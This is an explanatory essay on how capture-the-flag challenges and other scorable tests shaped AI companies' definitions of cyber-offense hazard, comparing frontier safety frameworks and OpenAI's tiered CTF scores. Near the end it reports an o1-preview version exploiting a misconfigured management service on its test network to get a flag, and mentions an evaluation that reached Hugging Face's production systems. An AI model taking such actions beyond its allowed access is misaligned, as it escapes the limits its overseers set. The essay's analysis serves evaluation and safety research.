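# How capture-the-flag challenges and other measurable tasks shaped definitions of AI cyber offense hazard

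## What hacking contests test and what a real intrusion involves

Cyber offense means breaking into someone else's computer systems to steal data, spy or cause damage. AI models can now do a good deal of this work, and the companies that build the most capable ones have committed to watching for the point at which this ability becomes a severe hazard. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds at which a developer has to test further or add safeguards.

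Many of the tests for whether a model has reached a threshold come from contests in which people hack for points. These contests are called capture-the-flag competitions, or CTFs, after the outdoor game. Players look for a planted secret string, the flag, and submit it to prove that they solved the problem. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, dates the well-known contest at the DEF CON security conference to 1996. AI researchers also use "CTF" for a single puzzle. *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 contest puzzles for testing language models, defines a CTF as a task in which the solver identifies a vulnerability and carries out an exploit to retrieve the flag. (An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to do something the owner does not allow.) How much a solved puzzle reveals about how dangerous a model is depends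 on how much of a real attack the puzzle contains.

### From prompt to flag

Take an invented challenge called Night Porter, much too easy to trouble any current model. The contest page shows the title, a value of 50 points and a prompt: "The porter at the Hotel Meridian leaves notes for the morning shift. Read this one." Below the prompt is a text file with a single line in it:

`iodj{qljkw_sruwhu}`

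The player knows from the rules that every flag in this contest begins with `flag{` and ends with a closing brace. The line has this format but starts with `iodj` instead of `flag`. Comparing the two, the player sees that each letter has been shifted three places forward in the alphabet, from f to i, l to o, and so on. Shifting the letters back gives `flag{night_porter}`. The player submits this, and the contest server checks it against a stored copy and awards 50 points.

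The weakness here was a cipher with only 25 possible keys, and a player could identify the right one from the known opening of the flag. Harder challenges follow much the same course. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes a player identifying the type of challenge, working out the vulnerability and then exploiting it. Night Porter has one flaw as a test, which is that a player who had recovered half the phrase could have guessed the rest. Janse van Rensburg and Baker describe two common kinds of flag: random strings, which nobody can guess, and short phrases, often jokes, which players enjoy but can sometimes guess. An example of the second kind is `ictf{all_work_and_no_play_makes_AI_a_dull_bot}`, the sample flag in Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition*, a guide to a student contest.

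Night Porter belongs to the cryptography category, where more serious puzzles involve flawed implementations of real protocols. In a web challenge, the player attacks a site, usually through its pages and the database behind them. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In binary exploitation ("pwn"), the player looks for input that makes a faulty program on a remote server misbehave to the player's advantage. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, add a miscellaneous class and forensics, the recovery of hidden data from files and recorded traffic. Forensics is closer to an investigator's work than to an attacker's. Difficulty also varies widely; OpenAI, for example, has sorted its challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels.

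All these categories share a scoring rule that needs no judge. The organisers know the answer beforehand, so a computer can compare two strings. Xi and colleagues, who run a contest for teams that work with language models, write a team's solve score as

S = 100 × (Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of challenge i, and sᵢ is 1 if the submitted flag matches the true one and 0 if it does not. A team that solves the challenges worth 50 and 150 points and fails the one worth 300 scores 40. For anyone testing AI this is very convenient. A laboratory can run the same puzzles on every new model, repeat them as often as it likes and compare the results across years, and a sceptic can rerun them. An expert's impression that a model "seems dangerous" has none of these properties.

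A flag is still narrow evidence. Xi and colleagues could not tell from a flag alone whether it was earned by the model, the person steering it, or both together. They therefore required conversation logs or records of the agent's actions, and gave no credit for a correct flag submitted without them. In 2025, solved challenges made up only 30% of a team's mark in their contest, with the rest going to creativity and presentation. The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that CTF scores are hard to compare between companies because developers equip their models with different tools, and that a model's training data may have included published solutions, a problem known as contamination.

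Night Porter is in the Jeopardy format, where every puzzle stands alone. In the other main format, attack-defence, teams break into servers, repair flaws to keep rivals out, and collect points at regular intervals for each machine they control. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider attack-defence a very practical model of real security work. They consider Jeopardy contests more like games, though they think organisers can largely correct for that by choosing suitable challenges. Attack-defence came first, but it is complicated and riskier to run, and Jeopardy is now the usual format.

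### What an intruder has to do

The best-known description of a real attack is the Cyber Kill Chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin developed at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to defend against well-resourced groups that run intrusion campaigns over several years. Their paper, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They called it a chain because a failure at any one stage interrupts the whole attack.

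MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It groups attackers' methods by tactic, meaning the reason for an action, and does not specify an order for the tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the October 2026 release. That release also adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the recorded campaigns.

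Suppose the Hotel Meridian were a real chain and a criminal group wanted money from it. Before touching any computer, the group has to choose this company out of thousands by judging who holds valuable data, who would pay and who defends badly. Hutchins and colleagues include that choice in reconnaissance, along with research into the target's staff and technology. Next, the group prepares its tools and delivers them to the hotel. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw attackers deliver their tools through email attachments, websites and USB devices. Exploitation is when the intruder's code runs, and it may not involve a software flaw, because deceiving an employee can work just as well.

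Night Porter resembles that moment and little else in the intrusion. The group now has one machine, perhaps at a reception desk, and has to keep it through restarts, password changes and clean-up, which is called persistence. It also needs a channel for sending instructions. The payment records are probably elsewhere, so the group explores the network, collects passwords, gains higher permissions and moves from machine to machine. It has to avoid notice while doing this. ATT&CK has two tactics for avoiding notice. Stealth covers making hostile actions look like normal behaviour, and Defense Impairment covers breaking the tools that defenders rely on. MITRE split an older tactic, Defense Evasion, into these two in April 2026. The Kill Chain has no stage for hiding, presumably because an intruder has to do it at every stage. The group copies the records or locks the systems only at the end.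 If it wants to spend the money, it also has to avoid leaving evidence of who it was, and neither scheme has a separate heading for that.

Set against these activities, a typical Jeopardy challenge covers the following:

| Activity | Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK tactics | Typical challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Part of reconnaissance | No separate tactic | No; the organisers supply it |
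| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Partly; the player studies one file or server |
| Preparing tools | Weaponization | Resource Development | Partly; the player may write an exploit |
| Entry | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution | Yes, above all in web and binary exploitation |
| Persistence | Installation | Persistence | No |
| Remote control | Command and control | Command and Control | Seldom |
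| Movement through the network | Part of actions on objectives | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement | Seldom; some puzzles require higher permissions on one machine |
| Evasion | No separate stage | Stealth, Defense Impairment | No |
| Objective | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | In token form; the player reads the flag |

The table describes typical contests, and some come closer to a real intrusion. *Cybench* describes challenges ranging from toy puzzles to highly accurate simulations of professional hacking, and attack-defence contests reward teams for keeping their hold on a machine, though not for avoiding notice. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* gives contests more credit than the table does. It states that well-designed challenges cover most real-world cybersecurity scenarios,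 and that the miscellaneous category can include social engineering (manipulating people). That seems right about subject matter, since a good contest covers most of the technical fields an attacker draws on. But web and cryptography challenges both test getting in, and adding more fields does not test what an attacker does in the weeks afterwards.

Hutchins and colleagues would have thought those weeks matter for judging a model. They called the security industry's preoccupation with zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and exploits for such flaws) "myopic", since the exploit is one part of a longer process. In one of their examples, an adversary uses the same zero-day exploit in December and again in March. Defenders block the delivery in December. By March the adversary has changed the packaging and the delivery route, and so gets further with the same exploit, past the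 defences that worked before, though others still work.

The kill chain can also support the use of CTF scores. If every stage is necessary, the scarcest skill limits the number of attacks, and a tester with little time should measure that skill. Exploit writing has long been rare and expensive. A criminal group that already knows how to pick victims, avoid detection and launder money might need only the exploit from a model, and a CTF score could be close to the right measure for that group. It would not be for a novice without that experience or for a model acting alone. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for these bottlenecks and adds that they may occur at any stage of the kill chain, so the right measure depends on which attacker a developer has in mind.

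### The streetlight effect

The common name for the worry about tests of this kind comes from a joke. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square, looking for a $2 bill. He lost it on Atlantic Avenue but is searching in Copley Square because "the light's better up here". O'Toole also found a 1945 joke dictionary in which the man is a drunk under a lamppost. In 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the story as a warning about research methods and called it the drunkard's search.

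The streetlight effect is looking where measurement is easy instead of where the thing sought is likely to be. Cyber testing fairly clearly favours the exploitation of software flaws because it is easy to score. An organiser can plant a flag behind a flaw and check whether the contestant submits the right string. Persistence would not be much harder to score, since a script can restart a machine and check whether the intruder still has access, but it takes a more elaborate set-up. Hiding is harder, because a score holds only for the particular defenders and alarms in the test. Choosing whom to attack has no stored correct answer against which a server could check a submission.

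People often confuse the streetlight effect with Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. Goodhart's law applies only when someone has a reason to influence the measure. If a developer trained its models heavily on contest puzzles to advertise a high score, the score might rise faster than the models' ability to attack real systems. A developer could also have a reason to keep the score low if a high one brought expensive safeguards. The streetlight effect can occur without any such pressure, as with the man in Copley Square, who was searching in the wrong place from the start.

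Poor construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is a separate problem in which a test fails to capture the concept it is named for. If a model passes a test of "exploitation skill" by recalling a published solution, the test is measuring memory. New, secret puzzles would fix that, but the resulting test could measure exploitation very well and still not measure persistence or evasion. Conversely, a developer might test evasion by asking a model to stay hidden in a cyber range (a simulated network for attacks of many steps), but learn little because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes of such exercises, the network has no defenders.

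### Definition, test and decision

Arguments about AI and hacking can easily confuse the written definition of a hazard, the tests used to apply it and the decision that follows. A framework might define the hazard as a model that can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The test might be a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. The developer might then decide that the model meets the definition and restrict access to it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these as thresholds, capability assessments and threshold determinations.

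A definition of hazard may include hiding from defenders even when no test measures it. A developer may declare a threshold reached out of caution when scores are inconclusive, or may dismiss a high score because the puzzles were unrealistic. The Forum holds that a single evaluation is unlikely to be enough and that determinations should rest on several kinds of evidence, but it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient. Many thresholds also depend on whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, and checking whether a submitted flag matches the correct string cannot determine that.

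Even if CTF puzzles dominate the tests, they shaped the definition only if somebody chose its wording partly because it could be tested. The Forum's account of how companies pick thresholds suggests that something like this does happen. Thresholds based on computing power are the easiest to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more risk. Developers cannot reliably estimate risk itself, though it is the right quantity to base a threshold on. Most firms have settled on capabilities, which the Forum rates as a better proxy for risk than computing power and easier to measure than risk. Measurability therefore influenced the wording before anyone ran a test. It is hard to call that simply a mistake, since a threshold that nobody can check commits a developer to very little.

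## What AI companies' definitions of cyber hazard say and which parts are tested

By late 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds of six of these developers, all Forum members, as worded in January 2026. Several thresholds refer to "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other tools would provide.

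| Company | What a model at the threshold could do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through zero-day exploit chains, complex malware or "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" |
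| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Bring about one of three outcomes: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft | High: help a low-to-medium skilled attacker carry out highly disruptive attacks. Critical: help a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or enable an expert group to use novel strategies against hardened targets |
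| OpenAI | High: remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plan and execute novel attacks from a high-level goal |

Amazon specifies even the attacker's level of education (an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations), whereas Google DeepMind's single sentence mentions no technique. None of the six companies explicitly mentions persistence or avoiding attribution, though Google DeepMind's "high impact cyber attacks" presumably include both, since an intruder who loses access in an hour seldom does severe damage. Microsoft also has a Medium level, the only entry that mentions identifying targets, which treats help with "generic target identification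 and planning" as a sign of modest capability.

Some of this wording has since changed. The Forum took Anthropic's entry from version 2.2 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated May 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber attacks. Anthropic covers cyber offense in a separate document that it publishes to comply with a California law. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026 and kept cyber among the misuse risks. OpenAI was still using its Critical level in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level.

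### Zero-days and known flaws

Every company in the table except Google DeepMind mentions vulnerabilities that nobody has found before. Published tests come closer to this part of the definitions than to most others, but many measure something easier. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited. OpenAI has used CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications with catalogued flaws, and Anthropic has used CyberGym, which also consists of known vulnerabilities in real software. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have used *Cybench*, the set of 40 contest puzzles. CyberMetric and SecBench test security knowledge, mostly with questions. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all cited, has a model repair ordinary bugs and doesn't involve attacks.

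Exploiting a known flaw can be far easier than finding a new one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, recently published flaws when given a description of each, and only 7% without one. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the Forum reports that developers already use newer ones to find unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects. The experiment still shows that a description can make exploitation much easier, so designers of known-vulnerability tests have to decide how much of it to give the model.

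Testers can't stockpile zero-days for a benchmark as contest organisers stockpile puzzles, because a flaw becomes a known vulnerability once they know about it and report it. A developer can instead have a model search current software and ask the maintainers to confirm what it finds. A confirmed flaw is strong evidence that the model can find zero-days, but counts are hard to compare between models because the next model will search software from which the earlier model's finds are gone. Because zero-day discovery is hard to score repeatedly, its inclusion in companies' definitions counts against the view that they chose those definitions only for convenience.

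### Whole attacks and hardened targets

Meta and OpenAI refer to automating an attack from end to end. Amazon's threshold is narrower and covers automating the development and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A cyber range is the natural test for the broader threshold because the model has to cross a network, not just break one program. The Forum's appendix of published evaluations has eleven entries under member firms' names, of which ten include capture-the-flag exercises and three include a cyber range.

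The Forum points out that a capture-the-flag exercise gives the model an explicit objective, while a real attacker works under ambiguous conditions. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that devises an attack strategy given only a high-level goal. A challenge that tells the model which server to attack only partly tests this ability, because the model doesn't have to make some of the decisions involved.

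"Hardened" is similarly vague. Microsoft's Critical level and both of OpenAI's levels use the word without much explanation. Meta gives an example of a well-protected network, which is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). An engineer can check both things, so Meta's wording is the easiest of these to turn into a test. But the example doesn't include anyone watching for intruders, so a simulated network with no defenders could satisfy it and still be very different from a bank with a security team on duty at night. The Forum says there is limited agreement about what counts as security "best practice" and suggests that companies may need to settle on a common meaning.

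A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it automates either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. If a test convincingly shows that a model can do the vulnerability work, the model has crossed the threshold, regardless of how well it can hide or plan. If the model fails that test, OpenAI still has to consider whether it can automate whole operations. Narrow tests are therefore much better at showing that a model has reached such a threshold than at showing that it has not.

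This makes it easier to defend caution based on a capture-the-flag score. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise between August and November 2025. The company began planning as though each new model could reach High, which it could do without believing that the exercise covered everything in the definition.

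### Hard-to-detect intrusions

Only Anthropic's entry mentioned detection. Its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 divided the cyber tests into web, cryptography, binary exploitation, reverse engineering, network challenges and *Cybench*. Most of these are contest categories, and none is named for avoiding detection. The network challenges may have involved some of the skills needed to avoid it, but a model can succeed in an unmonitored network even if its activity would be easy to detect.

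The Forum's advice has the same gap. It lists five capabilities that could indicate that a model has crossed a threshold: attack planning, discovery of a new zero-day exploit, development of complex malware, gaining higher privileges, and autonomous attack on a hardened target. The list omits staying hidden, although the Forum elsewhere includes it among the skills that a cyber range can assess. A range can assess this skill only if it includes defenders.

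The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness", but it is grouped with misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) rather than cyber misuse. The heading suggests that the concern is a model hiding from the people who oversee it. Some of the same skills would help a criminal hide in a company's network, but a developer could measure one kind of hiding and learn little about the other, because a model's overseers and a company's security team watch for different things.

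### Uplift

Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft define the hazard by the help a model gives people. The most direct way to measure that help is a controlled trial in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with a search engine or another tool. The Forum's appendix, which covers 2023 to 2025 and is not presented as complete, has 44 entries. Two of them include such a trial, and both are from Meta.

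Puzzle scores are indirect evidence about uplift. A model that solves difficult challenges alone can probably help a novice solve them too. A low score is less informative, because a model might fail at binary exploitation and still be good at writing deceptive emails or explaining how to keep access to a network. Amazon requires "material" uplift and Microsoft "meaningful" uplift, and the Forum accepts that developers have to judge for themselves how much help such words require. It leaves open whether a little help to thousands of novices should count the same as a great deal of help to one group.

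OpenAI instead defines its High level by the removal of bottlenecks, "including by" automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the company's 2025 revision, objects that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. That seems a fair worry about how people will read the threshold, but the wording might also cover a model that removes bottlenecks by assisting people. It is not obvious how a tester would establish that a model had done so.

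The Forum says that frameworks generally focus on unskilled attackers and do not set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced ones. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, since it includes helping an expert group develop novel strategies against hardened targets. Exploit tests suit that clause better than clauses about novices, because an expert group already has many of the other skills an attack requires.

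### Whether the definitions became narrower

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of these policies, and the wording of its definitions has mostly shifted from scores towards harm. If easy measurement had reshaped the definitions, the record should have shown the opposite shift.

Anthropic (2023) described two ways a model could reach "ASL-3", a level that required stronger safeguards. The misuse definition, which covered cyber attacks, was broad. A model would meet it if access to the model substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Anthropic planned to develop the cyber tests later, with experts. The autonomy definition covered early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help, and it included the test, a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks.

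Even that number left room for interpretation. For its Claude 3 models, Anthropic set the boundary at passing half the tasks, where one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies and government guidance from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls this boundary difficult to relate to risk to society. It is also much more cautious than it looks. A model that succeeded in a tenth of its attempts on half the tasks, and never on the others, would reach the boundary with an average success rate of

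½ × 10% + ½ × 0% = 5%.

Someone who read the original 50% as an average over all attempts would have expected a far more capable model.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also reduced the autonomy threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further investigation. The threshold's earlier definition, which depended on particular tasks, had lasted about a year. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had already replaced the original autonomy tasks with others it considered stronger, although the old policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a policy change first.

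The 2026 policy is even more general. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on developers making a strong argument for safety, and concedes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly. This is a good reason to prefer measurable definitions, because an outsider can check whether a model solved half the tasks on a published list much more easily than they can prove that an argument is too weak.

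Measurability did influence another part of the policy, Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The threshold names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields in which rapid progress could be dangerous. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". It also gives other reasons, including that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers. The disappearance of cyber attacks from the policy is harder to explain by measurability, because hacking skill is one of the easier dangerous capabilities to score.

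Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had "sharpened" its definitions in the third version to identify critical threats. The cyber threshold that the Forum quotes from that version depends on additional expected harm, which no benchmark in the Forum's list estimates. The fourth version added lower levels for the company to track. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, describes it as an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The written definitions at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thus stayed broad or become broader, and the narrowing happens when somebody chooses the tests.

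### Definitions made from tests

That choice is unusually visible in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft is a template that developers can adapt, and METR does not present it as its own ideal. The August 2025 text describes a dangerous model as one that could autonomously carry out damaging cyberattacks for no more than it would cost to employ human experts. The next sentence defines this numerically as solving, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

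The number is admirably clear, and two developers could apply it and expect to reach similar answers. But cost and damage have vanished between one sentence and the next, and so has the difference between a challenge and an attack. The 50% also means different things in the two settings. If attempts are independent and failure costs nothing, a model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in four attempts with probability

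1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

That is reasonable for a puzzle that can be restarted, but in a monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders and make the other three attempts useless.

Siddik's review, published in July 2026, defines a "cyber-capable" model as one that can perform offensive security tasks when it has suitable tools. These tasks include finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, moving between machines and chaining attack steps. Siddik calls the definition operational because it can be evaluated with tasks and benchmarks. One benchmark he cites is ExploitGym, in which a model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must produce a working exploit. The two strongest configurations succeeded in 157 and 120 of 898 cases.

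This definition is sensible for a literature review because it lets Siddik say which systems he means without first settling how dangerous they are. He warns that the benchmarks are not directly comparable and do not estimate the real-world risk of autonomous attacks. A company that used the definition for a safety threshold would need to get that estimate elsewhere. Siddik's list of vulnerabilities also goes beyond his definition, since it includes persistent remote control of compromised systems. For that item, he draws on a preliminary account of a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI evaluation reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

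The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines a broad written definition of cyber hazard with a narrow test. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Reflection considers two forms of cyber hazard: a severe attack on critical infrastructure, and a broader shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. It rates a model "Critical" if the model contributes decisively to either, and "Limited" if the model causes no material shift in the balance and does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

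Reflection tested Beam on 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Forty test individual skills, and ten are longer scenarios that run from reconnaissance to what an attacker does after getting in. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge and received credit only for the exact flag. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved more of the 14 hard challenges than all but one of the other models, but failed the single expert challenge. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. Reflection concludes that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation". That is generous, because Beam failed five easy challenges and most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones.

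Reflection acknowledges that the suite does not test persistence, large-scale discovery of new vulnerabilities, or operations against hardened real-world targets. The challenges include some malware and evasion scenarios, but no active defenders. The company calls strong performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift. It also says that better supporting software would probably have raised Beam's score, but that the drop between medium and hard challenges is too large for this to change its conclusion.

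That reasoning is fairly persuasive about an autonomous attacker, since a model that cannot finish a difficult scenario on an undefended machine will probably not manage a whole campaign against a defended one. It is weaker when the model assists a person, who might supply the missing exploit and want help with everything else. Reflection removed "operational tradecraft" from Beam's training data along with malware and exploits, so it evidently considers such knowledge dangerous, but the 50 challenges cannot show how much of it Beam learned anyway. The cyber section describes no trial like the small one Reflection ran for biological weapons, in which ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival model. The results of that trial were not statistically significant, but it did address uplift directly.

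Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk as Limited. It considered Beam's scores, how little Beam adds to tools already available, and how much defenders gain from an open release. A fuller set of tests might not have changed the rating, because the rating depends heavily on comparison with other available tools. If several open-weight models gained the ability to hide in networks at about the same time, each could be rated Limited because the others were available.

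## OpenAI's high school, collegiate and professional hacking challenges

In 2024, OpenAI began reporting its models' scores on high school, collegiate and professional hacking challenges in system cards, the safety-test reports that accompany its new models. The labels were easy to understand, but the scores were never a good measure of how close a model was to being as dangerous as a professional hacker. When OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, it was reporting only the professional scores and considering them alongside two other kinds of test.

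### Who sorted the challenges

OpenAI used 172 challenges across the three levels for GPT-4o in August 2024. A month later, its *o1 System Card*, which covered the o1-preview and o1-mini models, described a set of "over a hundred". Each challenge had to belong to one of the usual contest categories, have a working test environment and require non-trivial exploitation. OpenAI counted exploitation as non-trivial if the solver had to chain at least two steps and could not succeed by pasting in a textbook example. OpenAI's cybersecurity expert made that judgment by hand.

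An in-house expert also assigned the tiers, judging whether each challenge needed high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge and skills, according to OpenAI's November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The card gives no rubric for telling a hard collegiate challenge from an easy professional one, and describes no trial in which students and professionals attempted the same challenges.

OpenAI required the challenges to be non-trivial, except in the high-school tier. According to a footnote in the o1-preview card, this tier "is not used in any risk evaluations". The highest scores of 2024, which came from the high-school tier, therefore did not affect the risk ratings.

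### The scores in 2024

| Model | Date of card | Attempts allowed | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-mini | September | 12 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final | September | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final | September | 12 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, rescored | December | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
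| o1, near-final | December | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. OpenAI rated all these models Low for cybersecurity, the lowest of the four levels it then used.

The two sets of scores for o1-preview are a reason to treat the other scores with caution. In September, o1-preview solved none of the collegiate challenges. In December, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) put the figure at 25%. OpenAI wrote that the new results differed "slightly" from the old ones because it had updated its methods, which understates the collegiate increase. OpenAI described the model it tested for the o1 scores as near-final, and the blogger thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card was largely not about the o1 that OpenAI had released.

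### The tiers and the framework

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 version mentions the high school, collegiate and professional tiers, which appeared only as evidence in system cards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of cyber risk by what a model could do in an operation. A model reached Medium if it made human attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. These tasks included turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network, identifying valuable information, "remaining undetected" and reacting to defenders. The only capture-the-flag test was in a sample scorecard with placeholder results, and it compared human contestants' scores with and without help from ChatGPT.

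In the o1 cards, OpenAI tested the model alone, and all three of the cyber evaluations it listed were capture-the-flag sets. It concluded that the models did not advance "real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities" enough to reach Medium, but exploitation was only part of that level. None of the three sets timed a human attacker or included a defender to hide from. The conclusion was still probably right, since a model that solves at most a quarter of the collegiate puzzles, even with 12 attempts at each, is unlikely to double a professional's speed at breaking in. It is less well supported for a task like picking out valuable information, because even at its Low level, the framework included models that might usefully distil confidential material.

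OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels because, the company explained, they had played no operational part in its work. This also removed the phrase "remaining undetected". The 2023 High level had apparently included it by reference, since it covered whole operations "involving the above tasks". The 2025 wording mentions only end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets. Such operations presumably still involve avoiding detection. The definition became less explicit about evasion, but nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that it dropped the phrase because evasion was hard to test.

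Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI fully tracks a type of capability only if it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It uses automated tests as proxies, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can also ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming, and it makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership based on all the evidence. But if the automated scores, including those on hacking puzzles, stay below their thresholds, the group may conclude without further work that the model has not reached the High capability level.

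### Students and machines

The final o1-preview solved 7.3% of the professional challenges but none of the collegiate ones, although scores on a good scale of difficulty should fall as the tiers get harder. OpenAI attributed this to the professional set being much larger and more diverse. It added that most of the solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. The organisers had built one challenge around an advanced programming technique, but a much simpler technique worked.

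Shortcuts make the tier a poor measure of skill, because the model got credit for solving a professional challenge without showing much professional skill. They matter less if the tier is meant to measure danger, because the owners of real systems also fail to foresee every way in, and an intruder gains as much from a simple route as from a clever one.

In a stranger case, a version of o1-preview without its full safety training was given a challenge whose server failed to start because of a fault in OpenAI's test system. The model searched the test network, found a misconfigured management service and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the flag. OpenAI described this as benign troubleshooting, but also as an example of a model gathering extra resources to reach its goal. The model's actions were arguably closer to a real intrusion than the original puzzle was, and the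 puzzle's tier gives almost no information about them.

The high school, collegiate and professional tiers grade hacking challenges only by how much there is to learn. The best argument for this is that expertise is scarce. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI called the execution of a cyberattack a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience. If a professional challenge takes years of practice to solve, a model that solves it may ease a real shortage for attackers. Solving a high school challenge would not, so OpenAI had good reason to leave that tier out of its ratings. But in the same document, OpenAI described work such as translation and data analysis as a "sizable bottleneck" for attackers, although the skills involved were not very specialised. By OpenAI's own account, then, a skill can hold attackers back even if it doesn't take long to learn.

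Models also fail for reasons that students don't. OpenAI reported that in some failed attempts, GPT-4o printed files so large that they filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A larger context window could raise such a model's score in every tier even if the model had learned nothing new about hacking.

### From 27% to 76%

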